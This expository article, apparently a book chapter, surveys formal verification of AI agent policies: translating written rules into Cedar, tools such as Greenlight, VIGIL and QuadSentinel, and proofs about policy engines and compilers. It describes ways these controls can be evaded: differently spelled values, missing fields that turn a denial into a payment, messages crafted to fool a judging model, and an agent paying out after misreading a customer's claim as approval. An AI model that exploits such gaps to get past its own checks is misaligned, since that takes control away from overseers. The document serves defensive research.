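
The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) by the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, explains that a solver considers every order in which the agent could call its tools and searches for one that breaks a rule. The rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. The solver also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination, a feature that *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) also mentions. For example, an agent may have good reasons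 to read customer records and to post on a public help page, but with both permissions it can publish the records.

When a solver proves that a policy holds, the proof covers every scenario in the solver's model, so it doesn't rely on generalizing from one scenario to others. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, writes that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any situation, but that doesn't follow.

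After approval, Greenlight deploys the rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. There, the rules are enforced by ordinary monitoring, and network destinations are also denied by default. Greenlight can later propose new rules based on the agent's recent activity, but a person has to approve them.

AWS's documentation lists the assumptions behind each verdict, down to how numbers are rounded. Dickson picks out several:

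- The tools report truthfully what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't catch it.
- Greenlight doesn't know who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact.
- A rule that names one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. A rule against refunds to "Mastercard" might miss "MASTERCARD".
- The permission check covers the particular gateway that the company names. It doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different one.

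Some checks also end without a conclusion. Dickson advises companies to treat the conditions in every "verified, provided that" result as things they still have to confirm themselves, which seems right. The refund proof above, for instance, would hold only if the payment tool never pays more than the amount in the request. He also suggests running new rules in a mode that only logs the actions they would have blocked, and keeping a person involved in irreversible actions until the company has reason to trust the rules.

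Companies such as Delta Air Lines plan to use the service, but there is little experience with it in production so far. The requirement gap also remains and matters more when a language model drafted the rules.

### Lean4Agent and the agent's own workflow

Dogwood and Greenlight allow for an agent that may request anything. *Lean4Agent* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead formalises the workflow, the series of stages an agent is supposed to follow. For example, an agent that repairs software might read the bug report, find the faulty function, write a fix and run the tests.

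Each stage gets a precondition, the facts that must hold before it starts, and a postcondition, the facts that should hold when it ends. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a follow-up that uses a language model to write these annotations, describes three levels of facts. Some concern explicit variables, such as "the variable `patch` contains a change to the code". Others concern information that flows through the task without its own variable, such as "the agent knows which function is faulty". The highest level covers goals of the whole workflow, such as "the bug is fixed". Once the annotations are translated into Lean, the workflow can be checked for internal consistency. If the agent must know the faulty function before the fixing stage and no earlier stage is meant to find it, the check can expose this gap before the agent runs.

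Lean4Agent's two main parts are FormalAgentLib, a library for verification, and LeanEvolve, a method for refining workflows. Wang and colleagues evaluated both on 50 difficult problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 Python projects, and on 403 multiple-choice questions about recent AI papers. An agent solves a SWE-Bench problem if the project's tests pass after its change. Each of the 50 problems is worth two percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two workflows could easily be due to chance.

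Even a large improvement on these tests would be evidence of competence, not safety. The tests check the repaired software, not whether the agent read a password file or disabled a security check along the way. The score is also an average, whereas a safety property has to hold in every run. *Lean4AgenticRL*, for example, reports the mean of three attempts at the benchmark. A safety measure can even reduce competence, since an agent whose gateway denies every call breaks no rules but can't fix any bugs.

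Lean can prove that if every stage of such a workflow meets its postcondition, the next stage has what it needs. But a language model carries out the stages, and it may not meet their postconditions. Suppose the refund agent's workflow has a stage "get approval", with the postcondition "a manager has approved this refund", followed by a stage that pays. The workflow is consistent, but the model might misread a customer's "my manager said it's fine" as approval and pay. *Lean4AgenticRL* also uses the annotations as a basis for rewards in training, which may make the model follow the stages more often but doesn't guarantee the postconditions.

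Some postconditions can be checked while the agent runs. The Dogwood rule above blocks the payment unless the approval tool has returned a matching approval, regardless of what the model infers from the conversation. No similar event confirms the postcondition "the agent knows which function is faulty", so the workflow's proof still assumes that the model completed that stage correctly.

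## Turning written rules into formal policies

Every rule in the refund example began as an English sentence that someone had to turn into Cedar or Dogwood. Most companies keep their rules in prose, if they have written them down at all. In CBINEWS's article on Greenlight, Dickson says that policies sit in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, and in exceptions nobody recorded. Policies can also be numerous. According to Pogorelec, the mortgage-audit firm LoanLogics wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders get from government agencies, investors and banks.

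Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, could make that volume manageable. But the requirement gap remains, because a proof about the formal version doesn't show that the translation is correct. Tolmach and Klaus, in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), share Ammann's view that the specification is the main difficulty now that AI has made proofs easier to produce.

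### What "up to $500" means

Suppose the retailer's handbook contains the sentence "Agents may issue refunds of up to $500 without a manager's approval." The limit could apply to each refund, each order or each customer. If *a* is the amount requested, *o* the earlier refunds on the same order and *c* the earlier refunds to the same customer, the three conditions are:

- per refund: *a* ≤ 500
- per order: *a* + *o* ≤ 500
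- per customer: *a* + *c* ≤ 500

They give different answers for a customer who got a $400 refund for a coat last week and now wants a $300 refund for boots.

| The boots came from | Per refund | Per order | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same order as the coat | allow | needs approval | needs approval |
| a different order | allow | allow | needs approval |

The per-customer reading also needs a time period. Without one, a regular customer would use up the $500 after a few years and then need a manager for every return.

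If the retailer sells abroad, the currency matters too. An engine that compares only the numbers would require approval for a refund of 501 yen, worth a few dollars, but allow a refund of 500 Kuwaiti dinars, worth more than $1,500, without approval. The retailer could convert every amount to dollars, but it would have to choose between the exchange rate on the day of the order and the rate on the day of the refund. The sentence may instead cover only orders in dollars, which leaves orders in other currencies without a rule.

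The rule has nine possible readings, which combine three scopes with three ways to treat currency (compare the numbers without converting, convert them first, or apply the rule only to dollar amounts). Each reading can be written as a valid formal policy, and a solver can prove theorems about it.

### When a translation is correct

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion called mutual entailment. If N is the natural-language text and P the formal policy, it requires that:

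*In every state the system can reach, N and P give the same decision on every request.*

The state includes facts such as the refunds already paid, so a translation can be correct for every first refund and still be wrong for the boots. P also fails the criterion if it allows a refund that N forbids, which could let the agent break the company's rules, or if it forbids a refund that N allows, which makes a customer wait for no reason.

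No theorem can establish this agreement while N is in English, because theorems relate mathematical objects and "N allows this request" has no mathematical definition. Two managers can read the same handbook and disagree about the boots. Someone could write a formula N′ that gives the handbook one precise meaning, and a solver could then prove that N′ and P agree. But no theorem could establish that N′ matches the handbook, because the handbook is still in English.

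The retailer can gather statistical evidence instead, with the same limits as a statistical certificate for a neural network. If managers judge 300 random requests and agree with P on all of them, the retailer can be 95% confident that they would disagree with P on less than 1% of such requests. Other managers might have judged the same requests differently.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes among its open research problems bounding the remaining disagreement between N and P, and fixing the meaning of terms that the text usually leaves undefined, such as "sensitive" data or a "trusted" website. It also suggests restricting the form of the English to make checks on the translation more reliable. For the refund rule, the retailer could use a template with blanks for the amount, the currency, the scope of the limit and the period. Whoever fills in the blanks has to choose among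 the nine readings before translation starts.

### Letting a model write the policy

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes Cedar policies. A program first builds a Cedar schema from the agent's tool definitions. A language model then drafts the policies from the schema, the agent's system prompt and the policy documents.

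Two critics check each draft. The "hard" critic uses Cedar's own tools to look for syntax errors, fields that aren't in the schema, rules that conflict and rules that have no effect. It sends its error messages back to the model, which gets up to three retries. The "soft" critic uses two language-model calls to judge whether the draft matches the English.

The schema check catches invented names. If the model writes `context.refund_total` and the schema has no such field, the draft fails. But `context.amount <= 5000` passes, because 5000 is a valid number. If the schema contains the amount of the current refund but no running totals, the model can only write the limit per refund, and that version passes the check even if the retailer meant the limit per order. Only the soft critic could catch this error, and it can also misinterpret the ambiguous sentence.

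Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks with medical records. Another research group had written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark, with help from GPT-5.2, and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues ran the policy through their pipeline and replayed recorded agent runs against the resulting Cedar rules. On the 300 ordinary tasks, with the hand-coded rules already in force, the Cedar rules blocked 167 runs. They blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

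Mondl and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the pipeline covers more of the policy than the hand-coded rules do. It may, but the figures don't measure whether the translation is correct, since a policy that forbade every change to a record would also have blocked all 86. Judging correctness would require the rate of false alarms, which the paper doesn't give. Two rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before it changes a record, each fired 416 times across the experiments. Perhaps the recorded runs had no confirmation step. The totals also imply that Cedar blocked 82 runs in which the agent attempted no change, although Mondl and colleagues say such runs can't be blocked.

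The experiment also shows how incomplete a written policy can be. Of the 29 rules that blocked at least one call, 14 came from the code of the other group's server. A language model had transcribed these separately because they could not be derived from the policy text.

### Terms the system can't observe

Some rules use terms that don't correspond to anything in the agent's tool calls. A shop assistant can understand "Don't refund customers who abuse the returns policy", but no tool reports whether a customer has abused it. A model required to produce a formal rule may invent a criterion, such as "more than three returns in a month", that nobody at the company chose.

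*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written instructions that come with skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts for agents. It first turns the agent's tool calls into a list of events with named arguments. A language model then drafts rules using only the actions, arguments and values in its input, and marks any rule it can't express this way as "Unsupported". Ordinary code validates the draft, and an SMT solver, not the language model, decides whether the run breaks a rule.

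VIGIL doesn't enforce a rule marked as unsupported. The mark helps only if someone reads it and then adds a tool that supplies the missing fact, rewrites the rule, or gives the decision to a person. Marking the rule is still better than making up a rule about three returns, because the made-up rule would look like a finished translation.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 72 runs that broke a skill's instructions and 80 that didn't. It caught 69 of the violations and raised 8 false alarms. One false alarm came from an instruction about bulk changes to a calendar. The model dropped the word "bulk" when translating the instruction, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. The model also often mistranslates rules about order. When Li and colleagues removed the structured format that the model normally fills in, the model more often wrote flat prohibitions in place of rules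 such as "validate the archive before deleting the source", and the share of violations caught fell from 95.8% to 90.3%.

These results apply to fairly clear instructions, because Li and colleagues excluded cases with an ambiguous specification. Real instructions are less clear. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, they found a Cloudflare package whose example passes a secret in a way that its rules forbid, so no formal policy can agree with both.

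Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, keep the unobservable terms and have a language model judge them. Before deployment, a model splits the policy into yes-or-no predicates and logical rules, which experts can review. "Do not publish sensitive info" becomes

¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content).

While the agents work, a smaller model reads their messages and tool calls and decides which predicates are true. A program can then evaluate the rule's formula exactly. But if the model fails to recognise a password as sensitive, the formula comes out true and the agent can publish the password. A language model also makes the final decision to allow or block an action, based on which rules were broken and how suspicious each agent has looked so far.

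With Reddit's user rules as its policy, QuadSentinel blocked 85.2% of the harmful tasks and 2.3% of their harmless variants on the AgentHarm benchmark. A missed case could come from a bad translation of Reddit's rules or from a model that misjudged a predicate. These errors need different fixes, but the percentages don't distinguish between them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses, including the possibility that an attacker writes a message to fool the model that judges the predicates.

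### Comparing translations

A solver can compare two formal policies, though it can't compare a formal policy with English. The retailer could have several models translate the handbook separately, then run containment queries in both directions between the translations. If one model writes the per-refund limit and another the per-order limit, the solver returns a case like the boots. If one writes "less than $500" and another "at most $500", it returns a refund of exactly $500.

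Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove It, Part 2* how Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply this idea to chatbots' answers. A company uploads a policy document, and the service extracts variables and if-then rules. When the chatbot answers a customer, several language models each translate the question and answer into statements about those variables. If the translations are logically equivalent, a solver checks them against the rules. Otherwise the service returns "AMBIGUOUS" with two interpretations, and the chatbot can ask the customer which one is right.

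In one of Amazon's examples, a chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. The down payment is 8.57% of the price, and an extracted rule excludes conventional mortgages below 20%, so the solver finds the answer invalid. Many American lenders do offer conventional mortgages with less than 20% down if the borrower buys mortgage insurance. Suppose a lender's document allowed this but the extraction dropped the clause about insurance. Every translation of the customer's question would agree, and the verdict would still be wrong. The parallel translations only check how the service translates the conversation, so the company has to review the extracted rules itself.

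Amazon advertises "up to 99 percent verification accuracy". Buliani and colleagues say this comes from a Carnegie Mellon dataset of questions whose answers depend on conditions. When the service marked an answer "VALID", it was right over 99% of the time. They don't report how many correct answers got that mark, or how often "invalid" was right. A service that marked only the easiest tenth of the answers "VALID" and called the rest ambiguous could reach the same figure. At 99%, up to 1,000 of a company's 100,000 "VALID" answers a month could be wrong. The figure also doesn't apply to policies for agents, since it measures judgements about answers and not translations into Cedar.

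Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it may seem. If two models each dropped a qualifier in 5% of translations, and their errors were independent, both would drop it in only 0.25%. But models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. They may all translate "up to $500" as a limit per refund, because that is what the phrase usually means. If the retailer meant a limit per order, comparing the translations would not reveal the error.

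### Asking people about cases

The retailer's managers know what the rule is for, but most of them can't read Cedar. They can answer questions about specific cases, such as "This customer got $400 back on an order last week and wants another $300 on the same order. Should the agent pay without asking you?" A solver can generate such questions by finding a request on which two candidate policies disagree. Telling nine readings apart takes at least four yes-or-no answers in the worst case, since three answers can distinguish only eight.

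Greenlight serves a similar purpose by previewing which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block. Recorded calls are good for spotting a rule that would stop ordinary business, but they are less useful for finding rare errors, because last month's log may not include any customer with two large returns. A solver can generate cases without relying on the log, but it can only distinguish between interpretations of a rule that someone has already written down.

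Judged cases remain useful after the first translation. Tolmach and Klaus mention that formal models can be used for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change. The retailer can likewise check its policy against its managers' answers after each change.

A manager may also reject a case that the handbook plainly allows, such as a $450 refund on a gift card bought ten minutes ago with a new account. The translation is then correct, but the handbook needs another rule. Comparing translations can't reveal the missing rule, because they all start from the same incomplete text.

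Round-trip translation lets people check a policy by reading it instead of judging cases. A model that hasn't seen the handbook translates the Cedar policy back into English, and a manager compares the result with the original. For the refund policy, a careful translation would be "any user may issue any single refund of 500 or less, whatever the currency, and larger ones with approval". The phrases "any single" and "whatever the currency" should make the manager question the policy. This method would probably have caught the missing "bulk" in VIGIL's calendar rule.

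Checking a formal policy by translating it back into English fails if the back-translation is as vague as the original. "Refunds up to $500 don't need approval" looks like a match for the handbook, whichever reading the Cedar policy contains. One can catch this by formalizing the back-translation and having a solver compare the result with the first policy. If the two differ, the English version was too loose or someone mistranslated it. If they match, the manager has somewhat better reason to trust the English version as a description of the policy, but still has to decide whether that policy is the right one.

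### Platzer's objection

The computer scientist André Platzer, who works on proofs about physical systems such as trains and aircraft, objected to Greenlight in December 2026 that one can never be sure someone has formalized English correctly. He is right, because no theorem can prove that a formal statement matches an English one. Comparing translations and judging cases can find errors but can't show that none are left.

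The usual reply is that people can at least inspect and correct an explicit rule. An agent that gets the handbook in its prompt also has to interpret "up to $500", but it does so inside a neural network, perhaps differently for each customer, and leaves no rule for anyone to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that explicit policies allow safe corrections. If an engineer only narrows the permitted actions, everything the policy already excluded stays excluded. Adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't guarantee this.

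Li and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support. They also had a language model judge the same runs directly from the written instructions. It caught 48 of the 72 violations and raised 5 false alarms, while VIGIL caught 69 and raised 8. At least where the instructions were clear, a fallible translation followed by exact checking found many more violations than the model's direct judgment.

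The reply depends on someone inspecting the rules. A manager can check ten refund rules in an afternoon, but LoanLogics has thousands of policies, and a tired reviewer will approve a rule that looks plausible. The retailer can also declare the Cedar policy to be the official rule and the handbook a commentary on it. This settles any disagreement between them, though the official rule may still not be what the retailer wanted. A mortgage firm such as LoanLogics can't do this with rules that a government agency wrote.

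### Rules that need judgement

Nobody can list the possible readings of "Be considerate to upset customers" and choose one, as they could with "up to $500". The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda makes a similar distinction in CBINEWS's article, where he says that the finance department can set a refund cap, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. He also notes that security, legal, communications and finance staff first have to agree on the rules, which is hard even for the cap.

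A practical test is to give two employees the log of a run and ask whether the agent broke the rule. If they need only the recorded facts and always agree, the rule is a good candidate for Cedar or Dogwood. They would agree about the refund limit once the retailer has chosen an interpretation. To decide whether the agent was "considerate", they would have to discuss tone, timing and what the customer had been through. Assessing honesty and harmlessness in a neural network requires similar judgment.

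Parts of such an instruction can still become formal rules. The retailer might require the agent to transfer any customer who asks for a person, or let it add a goodwill credit of up to $20 once per order. The rest belongs in the system prompt and in training. The retailer should not replace it with a rule chosen because it is easy to check, such as "Every message to an upset customer contains an apology", because an agent that followed that rule would frustrate customers.

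The retailer could also follow QuadSentinel and let a model judge a predicate such as `customer_upset`. The risk is small if the predicate sends the conversation to a human employee, since a wrong judgement would waste a few minutes of the employee's time or leave a customer with the agent a little longer. Using the predicate to raise the refund limit to $1,000 is riskier, because customers will learn to sound upset to get larger refunds.

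## Compilers and engines proved to keep a policy's meaning

A solver can prove that the retailer's Cedar policy never allows an unapproved refund above $500. That theorem covers the policy's text and the semantics of Cedar, but not the program that guards the payment tool, which has to interpret the text or run a translation of it into another language. If the program gets the policy wrong, the agent can pay out $900 without approval even though the theorem is true.

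### Semantic preservation

Write ⟦P⟧(*r*) for the decision, allow or deny, that the semantics assigns to a request *r* under a policy P. A compiler turns P into executable code, and running this code on *r* produces an actual decision. The compiler has semantic preservation if, for every policy P that it accepts,

*for every request r, run(compile(P), r) = ⟦P⟧(r).*

Many engines interpret the policy instead of compiling it, so the left side of the equation is engine(P, *r*). If the equation holds, whatever a solver proves about ⟦P⟧ also holds for the program's decisions.

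The model for such theorems is CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct in the proof assistant Coq. Suppose CompCert translates a program without reporting an error, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. The theorem then guarantees that the translated program's inputs and outputs, and whether it ever stops, match a behaviour that C's semantics allows for the original. (C leaves some choices open, such as which of two function calls to evaluate first, so the theorem can't require one particular behaviour. A Cedar policy has exactly one decision for each request, which is why a plain equation is enough.)

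CompCert's theorem doesn't cover running time or memory use. In early versions, the proof also didn't cover parsing the C source or assembling and linking the output. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers by generating random C programs with a tool called Csmith and comparing the results from different compilers. They found errors in CompCert's unproved front end but none in its proved optimiser after about six processor-years of testing. They also found that CompCert's model of the target machine allowed numbers of any size in an instruction where the real processor has room for only 16 bits.

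### How a denial becomes a payment

Suppose the retailer adds a ceiling of $5,000 that no approval can lift:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when {
  context.amount > 5000 ||
  (context.amount > 500 && !context.approved)
};
```

A solver can prove that these policies allow no refund above $5,000. Cedar evaluates `||` from left to right and stops at the first true operand. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) includes this rule in a short definition of the semantics. For a $9,000 refund, the left side of the `||` in the forbid policy is true, so the policy applies whatever the rest contains.

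A compiler might instead produce code that evaluates both sides before combining them. This is harmless as long as the data are complete, because no part of a Cedar expression can change any data. But if a fault in the approval system leaves `approved` out of the context, the compiled code hits an error when it tries to read the missing field. It then follows Cedar's rule for errors and skips the forbid policy. Only the permit policy remains, so the agent pays out $9,000. For this request, ⟦P⟧(*r*) is deny but run(compile(P), *r*) is allow.

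Moving rules between engines can produce the same result. Sankar and colleagues' engine denies a call on any error. If someone copies its rules word for word into Cedar, a forbid rule that ends in an error no longer blocks the call. Ordinary tests would catch either bug only if someone thought to test a large refund with a missing field.

### Omega's translation to Rego

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs agents on encrypted cloud machines so that even the cloud's operator can't read or alter their data. Omega has its own policy language, whose building blocks include `functionIs(f)` for the function an agent tries to call, `argVal(a)` for the value of an argument, and `numCalls(f)` for the number of calls. A compiler translates the policies into Rego, and Rego's usual engine, the Open Policy Agent, evaluates them outside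 the agent's reach.

The compiler checks the syntax of each policy, writes a Rego rule for each statement, and adds a rule that allows an action only if all the constraints hold. Bodea and colleagues don't prove that the Rego rules mean the same as the original policy. The equation above would be hard even to state for Omega, because a table of short descriptions defines the language. The table describes `argVal(a)` only as the value of argument *a*, so it is unclear what happens when the agent doesn't supply that argument.

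Suppose the retailer allows refund calls that satisfy ¬gt(argVal(amount), 500), meaning the amount is not greater than 500. In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is undefined, and `not` turns undefined into true. If the compiler translates ¬ as `not`, an agent that leaves out the amount passes the check, and the refund tool might then refund the whole order. Nobody could settle whether this is a compiler bug or a correct translation of a careless policy.

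Omega's formal proof covers its attestation, the procedure by which a user checks remotely which software is running, rather than its policy compiler. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a prover for security protocols, to verify that if the check succeeds, the user's result came from a genuine Omega instance with the expected configuration. The user can therefore be confident about which compiler translated the policy, but the proof doesn't show that the compiler translated it correctly.

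Developers can also leave the compiler unproved and check each translation separately. For every policy, a solver searches for a request on which the source and the output give different decisions. Compiler researchers call this translation validation, and CompCert uses it for some of its steps, with a proved checker. The method needs an exact semantics for both languages, in a form that a solver can handle, so it suits Cedar better than Rego.

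### Cedar's two versions

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach called verification-guided development. The Cedar team writes each core component twice. A short version in Lean defines what the component should do, and the team proves theorems about it. A longer version in Rust, a programming language suited to fast and secure software, runs in production. The evaluator and authorizer, which together decide requests, take 897 lines in Lean and 4,877 in Rust.

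The Lean theorems establish that a satisfied forbid policy always leads to a denial, that the order of the policies does not affect the result, and that evaluation always ends. The hardest proof shows that evaluating a policy the validator accepts never produces a type error. These theorems do not cover the Rust code, so a test program generates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, runs the Lean and Rust versions on them, and reports any disagreement. Amazon runs these tests daily, with six hours for each property.

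The proofs revealed four bugs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing found 21 bugs, including ten cases where the Lean model and the Rust code behaved differently. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the Lean model didn't. Some programs read 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1, so a rule meant to allow access from one network could allow it from another. In another case, the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, and the team dropped the feature.

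The count of 21 bugs found by testing and 4 by proof overstates the advantage of testing. Eight of the 21 were in the parser and the formatter, which have no Lean model and so no proofs. Three more were in the validator, and the tests found them before the team had finished its proof, which would probably have exposed them. In some disagreements between the Lean model and the code, the model was wrong. Finding those errors was useful because a theorem about a wrong model gives little assurance about the code.

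Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. One was the bug that kept the validator from finishing, which random inputs were very unlikely to trigger. Another violated semantic preservation because the Rust evaluator implemented the `in` operator incorrectly, and the test generator never produced an input that exposed the error. The managers' exemption from the refund limit depends on `in`, so a bug of this kind could give the exemption to the wrong people even though every theorem about the policy is still true. The team has fixed all nine bugs.

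Disselkoen and colleagues kept a separate Rust version rather than compiling and deploying the Lean model because few programmers know Lean, its libraries are limited, and debugging would mean working through generated C code. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 they judged the tools for this too limited. By contrast, Tether, a monitor for agents, uses one Lean definition as both specification and running check.

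### SymCert and the solver's formulas

The containment queries that compare old and new policies depend on another translation, from Cedar into formulas for an SMT solver. If a formula doesn't match its policy, the solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" may be correct for the formula but wrong for the policy. The equation to prove is that the formula's value equals ⟦P⟧(*r*) for every request *r*. SymCert, Torlak's Lean implementation of this translation, includes a proof that the equation holds.

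The translation must also preserve errors, so each formula records whether the original expression would end in an error. The mistake with the $9,000 refund would therefore make the proof fail. Torlak reports that error handling and shortcuts for simplifying formulas caused subtle bugs during development, which the proofs caught.

A first attempt in Dafny, another verification language, took about 8,000 lines for part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. The Lean proof is easier to follow because it splits the theorem into two facts. For example, the condition `context.amount <= 500 || context.approved` becomes the formula (*a* ≤ 500) ∨ *p*.

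- It makes no difference whether one translates first and fills in the values afterwards, or the other way round. With *a* = 900 and *p* true, the formula becomes (900 ≤ 500) ∨ true, which is true. Translating the condition with 900 and true already in place also gives true.
- When all the values are in place, the translation gives the same answer as Cedar's evaluator.

Together these give

value of the formula at *r* = translation of P with *r* filled in = ⟦P⟧(*r*),

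and this last step takes four lines of Lean.

SymCert also has to turn the solver's answers back into requests that a person can read. A solver's counterexample assigns groups to infinitely many possible users, and it can include circular memberships among groups that the policies never use. SymCert reduces this to a finite example without circular memberships, and Torlak proved that the policies give the same results on it. Cutler and colleagues' earlier work included a proof on paper for the translation of part of Cedar, but no method for this step.

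Writing the Lean code took 158 hours, and proving it correct took another 505. After that, Torlak could add five analyses and their proofs in one working day. The analyses check whether a set of policies denies everything or allows everything, and whether one set contains, equals or never overlaps with another.

The proof assumes that the solver is correct, along with a 566-line component that connects it to the rest. This is a real gap, because Philipp found that several solvers gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, though certificates could close it. The larger gap is between the Lean code and the Rust code used in production. Amazon's developers ported SymCert and its analyses to Rust and, as with Cedar's engine, test the Rust version against the Lean one every day. Amazon therefore has a proof that a Lean analyser agrees with a Lean definition of Cedar, but only extensive testing to show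 that the Rust analyser and engine agree with them. A bug would do harm only if it survived those tests and affected somebody's policy. That is unlikely for any one policy, but an attacker who knew of such a bug could look for a company that it affects.

### Proofs about the code that runs

Since 2024 the tools for proving Rust code correct have improved a lot. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs in Lean about SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. The Aeneas program translates the Rust source into Lean, so engineers can write ordinary Rust and prove theorems about the translation. The guarantee depends on Aeneas and the Rust compiler both translating the code faithfully.

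Teams that write the original program in Lean also have to trust the tool that turns it into deployed code. SampCert is a verified library that AWS uses to add random noise to private data. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a custom program extracts SampCert's deployed code, so the trusted base includes that program instead of Lean's compiler.

Proving theorems about the machine code removes the source-language compiler from the trusted base altogether. In November 2026 Google DeepMind did this for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, built a formal semantics of AArch64, the instruction set of most phones, which defines what each instruction does to the processor and its memory. They then had AI agents prove in Lean that the compiled code provides security properties of the Signal protocol:

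- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper can't learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication:** a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** the conversation can become private again after a theft of keys.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), put the figure at "over three million". *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the analysed code as 560 kilobytes. An AArch64 instruction takes up four bytes, so the code contains at most 140,000 instructions. At 6.5 million lines, that is more than 40 lines of proof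 per instruction.

People were involved mostly at the start, when they guided an agent that wrote the specifications. The prover agents then worked on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that no proof covers, which contain the specifications and the semantics of AArch64. If that semantics gets an instruction wrong, the theorem applies to a model that differs from the real hardware, as happened with CompCert's 16-bit field.

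The proofs also cover only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that they concern a harness, a small program built around the library's code for one-to-one messaging. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (ways a secret can leak, such as through the time a calculation takes) among the exclusions. The work found no new flaws in the parts it covered.

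Machine-code proofs of protocols predate this project. Nasrabadi (2025) presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying protocol implementations in the machine code of two processor families. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim, more specifically, to be the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

A proof about machine code covers only one compiled file, so the agents have to repair it when Signal's developers change the library or compile it with different settings. CompCert's theorem, by contrast, covers every program compiled with it. This limitation matters less for a policy engine, which reads policies as data. One proof about the engine's machine code could establish engine(P, *r*) = ⟦P⟧(*r*) for all policies, and the retailer could then change its refund limit without a new proof. That proof would also have caught the faulty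 `in` operator.

### One policy for several layers

An agent's actions usually pass through several kinds of software. A gateway may check the agent's tool calls, while the network restricts which servers it can reach. If different teams maintain these rules, one team may tighten a limit while another forgets to.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, propose writing the policy once and compiling it for every layer. They start from an existing language for deciding which AI model should answer a request. Its conditions can include scores from classifiers, such as the probability that a message contains personal data. The language has no loops or changing variables, so the compiler can check a policy before it produces any output. How far the work had come in March 2026 depends on the layer:

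| Layer | Status |
|---|---|
| Choice of AI model for each request | in production |
| Decision code for two agent frameworks | prototype |
| Checks on tool calls and on messages between agents | prototype, not connected to a running server |
| Kubernetes configuration | prototype generates valid files, and one extension needs adoption by another project |
| Configuration of network devices | prototype generates files, but nobody has tried them on a live server |

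The compiler checks that every request reaches a decision, that every name in the policy refers to something, and that no branch is unreachable because an earlier one always applies first. It can detect unreachable branches when the conditions are simple, such as whether a user has a certain role. For similarity scores, the answer depends on assumptions about the model that computes them, and the compiler needs access to that model, which most companies' build processes don't yet provide. For classifiers, only testing is possible. A tamper-evident version of the decision log is still a proposal.

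Chen and colleagues call consistency across the layers a compiler invariant. The compiler supports this by putting a hash, a short fingerprint of the source, into every file it generates. Matching hashes show that two files came from the same policy, but not that they mean the same thing, because a bug in the part of the compiler that writes network rules would produce incorrect rules in a file that still had the correct hash.

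A policy can't mean exactly the same thing in every layer. It may restrict an agent to one company's servers by name, but standard Kubernetes network rules work with numerical addresses. Even the same number can have different effects. In one of the prototypes, a rule for recognising a certain kind of request worked with a similarity threshold of 0.70 on users' messages but failed its tests on tool calls, because the extra technical text in a tool call lowers the score. Chen and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.65 for tool calls.

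A proof would therefore need a different theorem. If an action has to pass every layer, and allowᵢ(*r*) means that layer *i* lets *r* through, the goal is

allow₁(*r*) ∧ allow₂(*r*) ∧ … ∧ allowₙ(*r*) = ⟦P⟧(*r*).

This allows the network layer to permit more than the policy does, as long as the gateway blocks the excess, but it doesn't allow any layer to block an action that the policy permits. Chen and colleagues call their work a position paper and don't prove a theorem of this kind.

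### Reading the theorem

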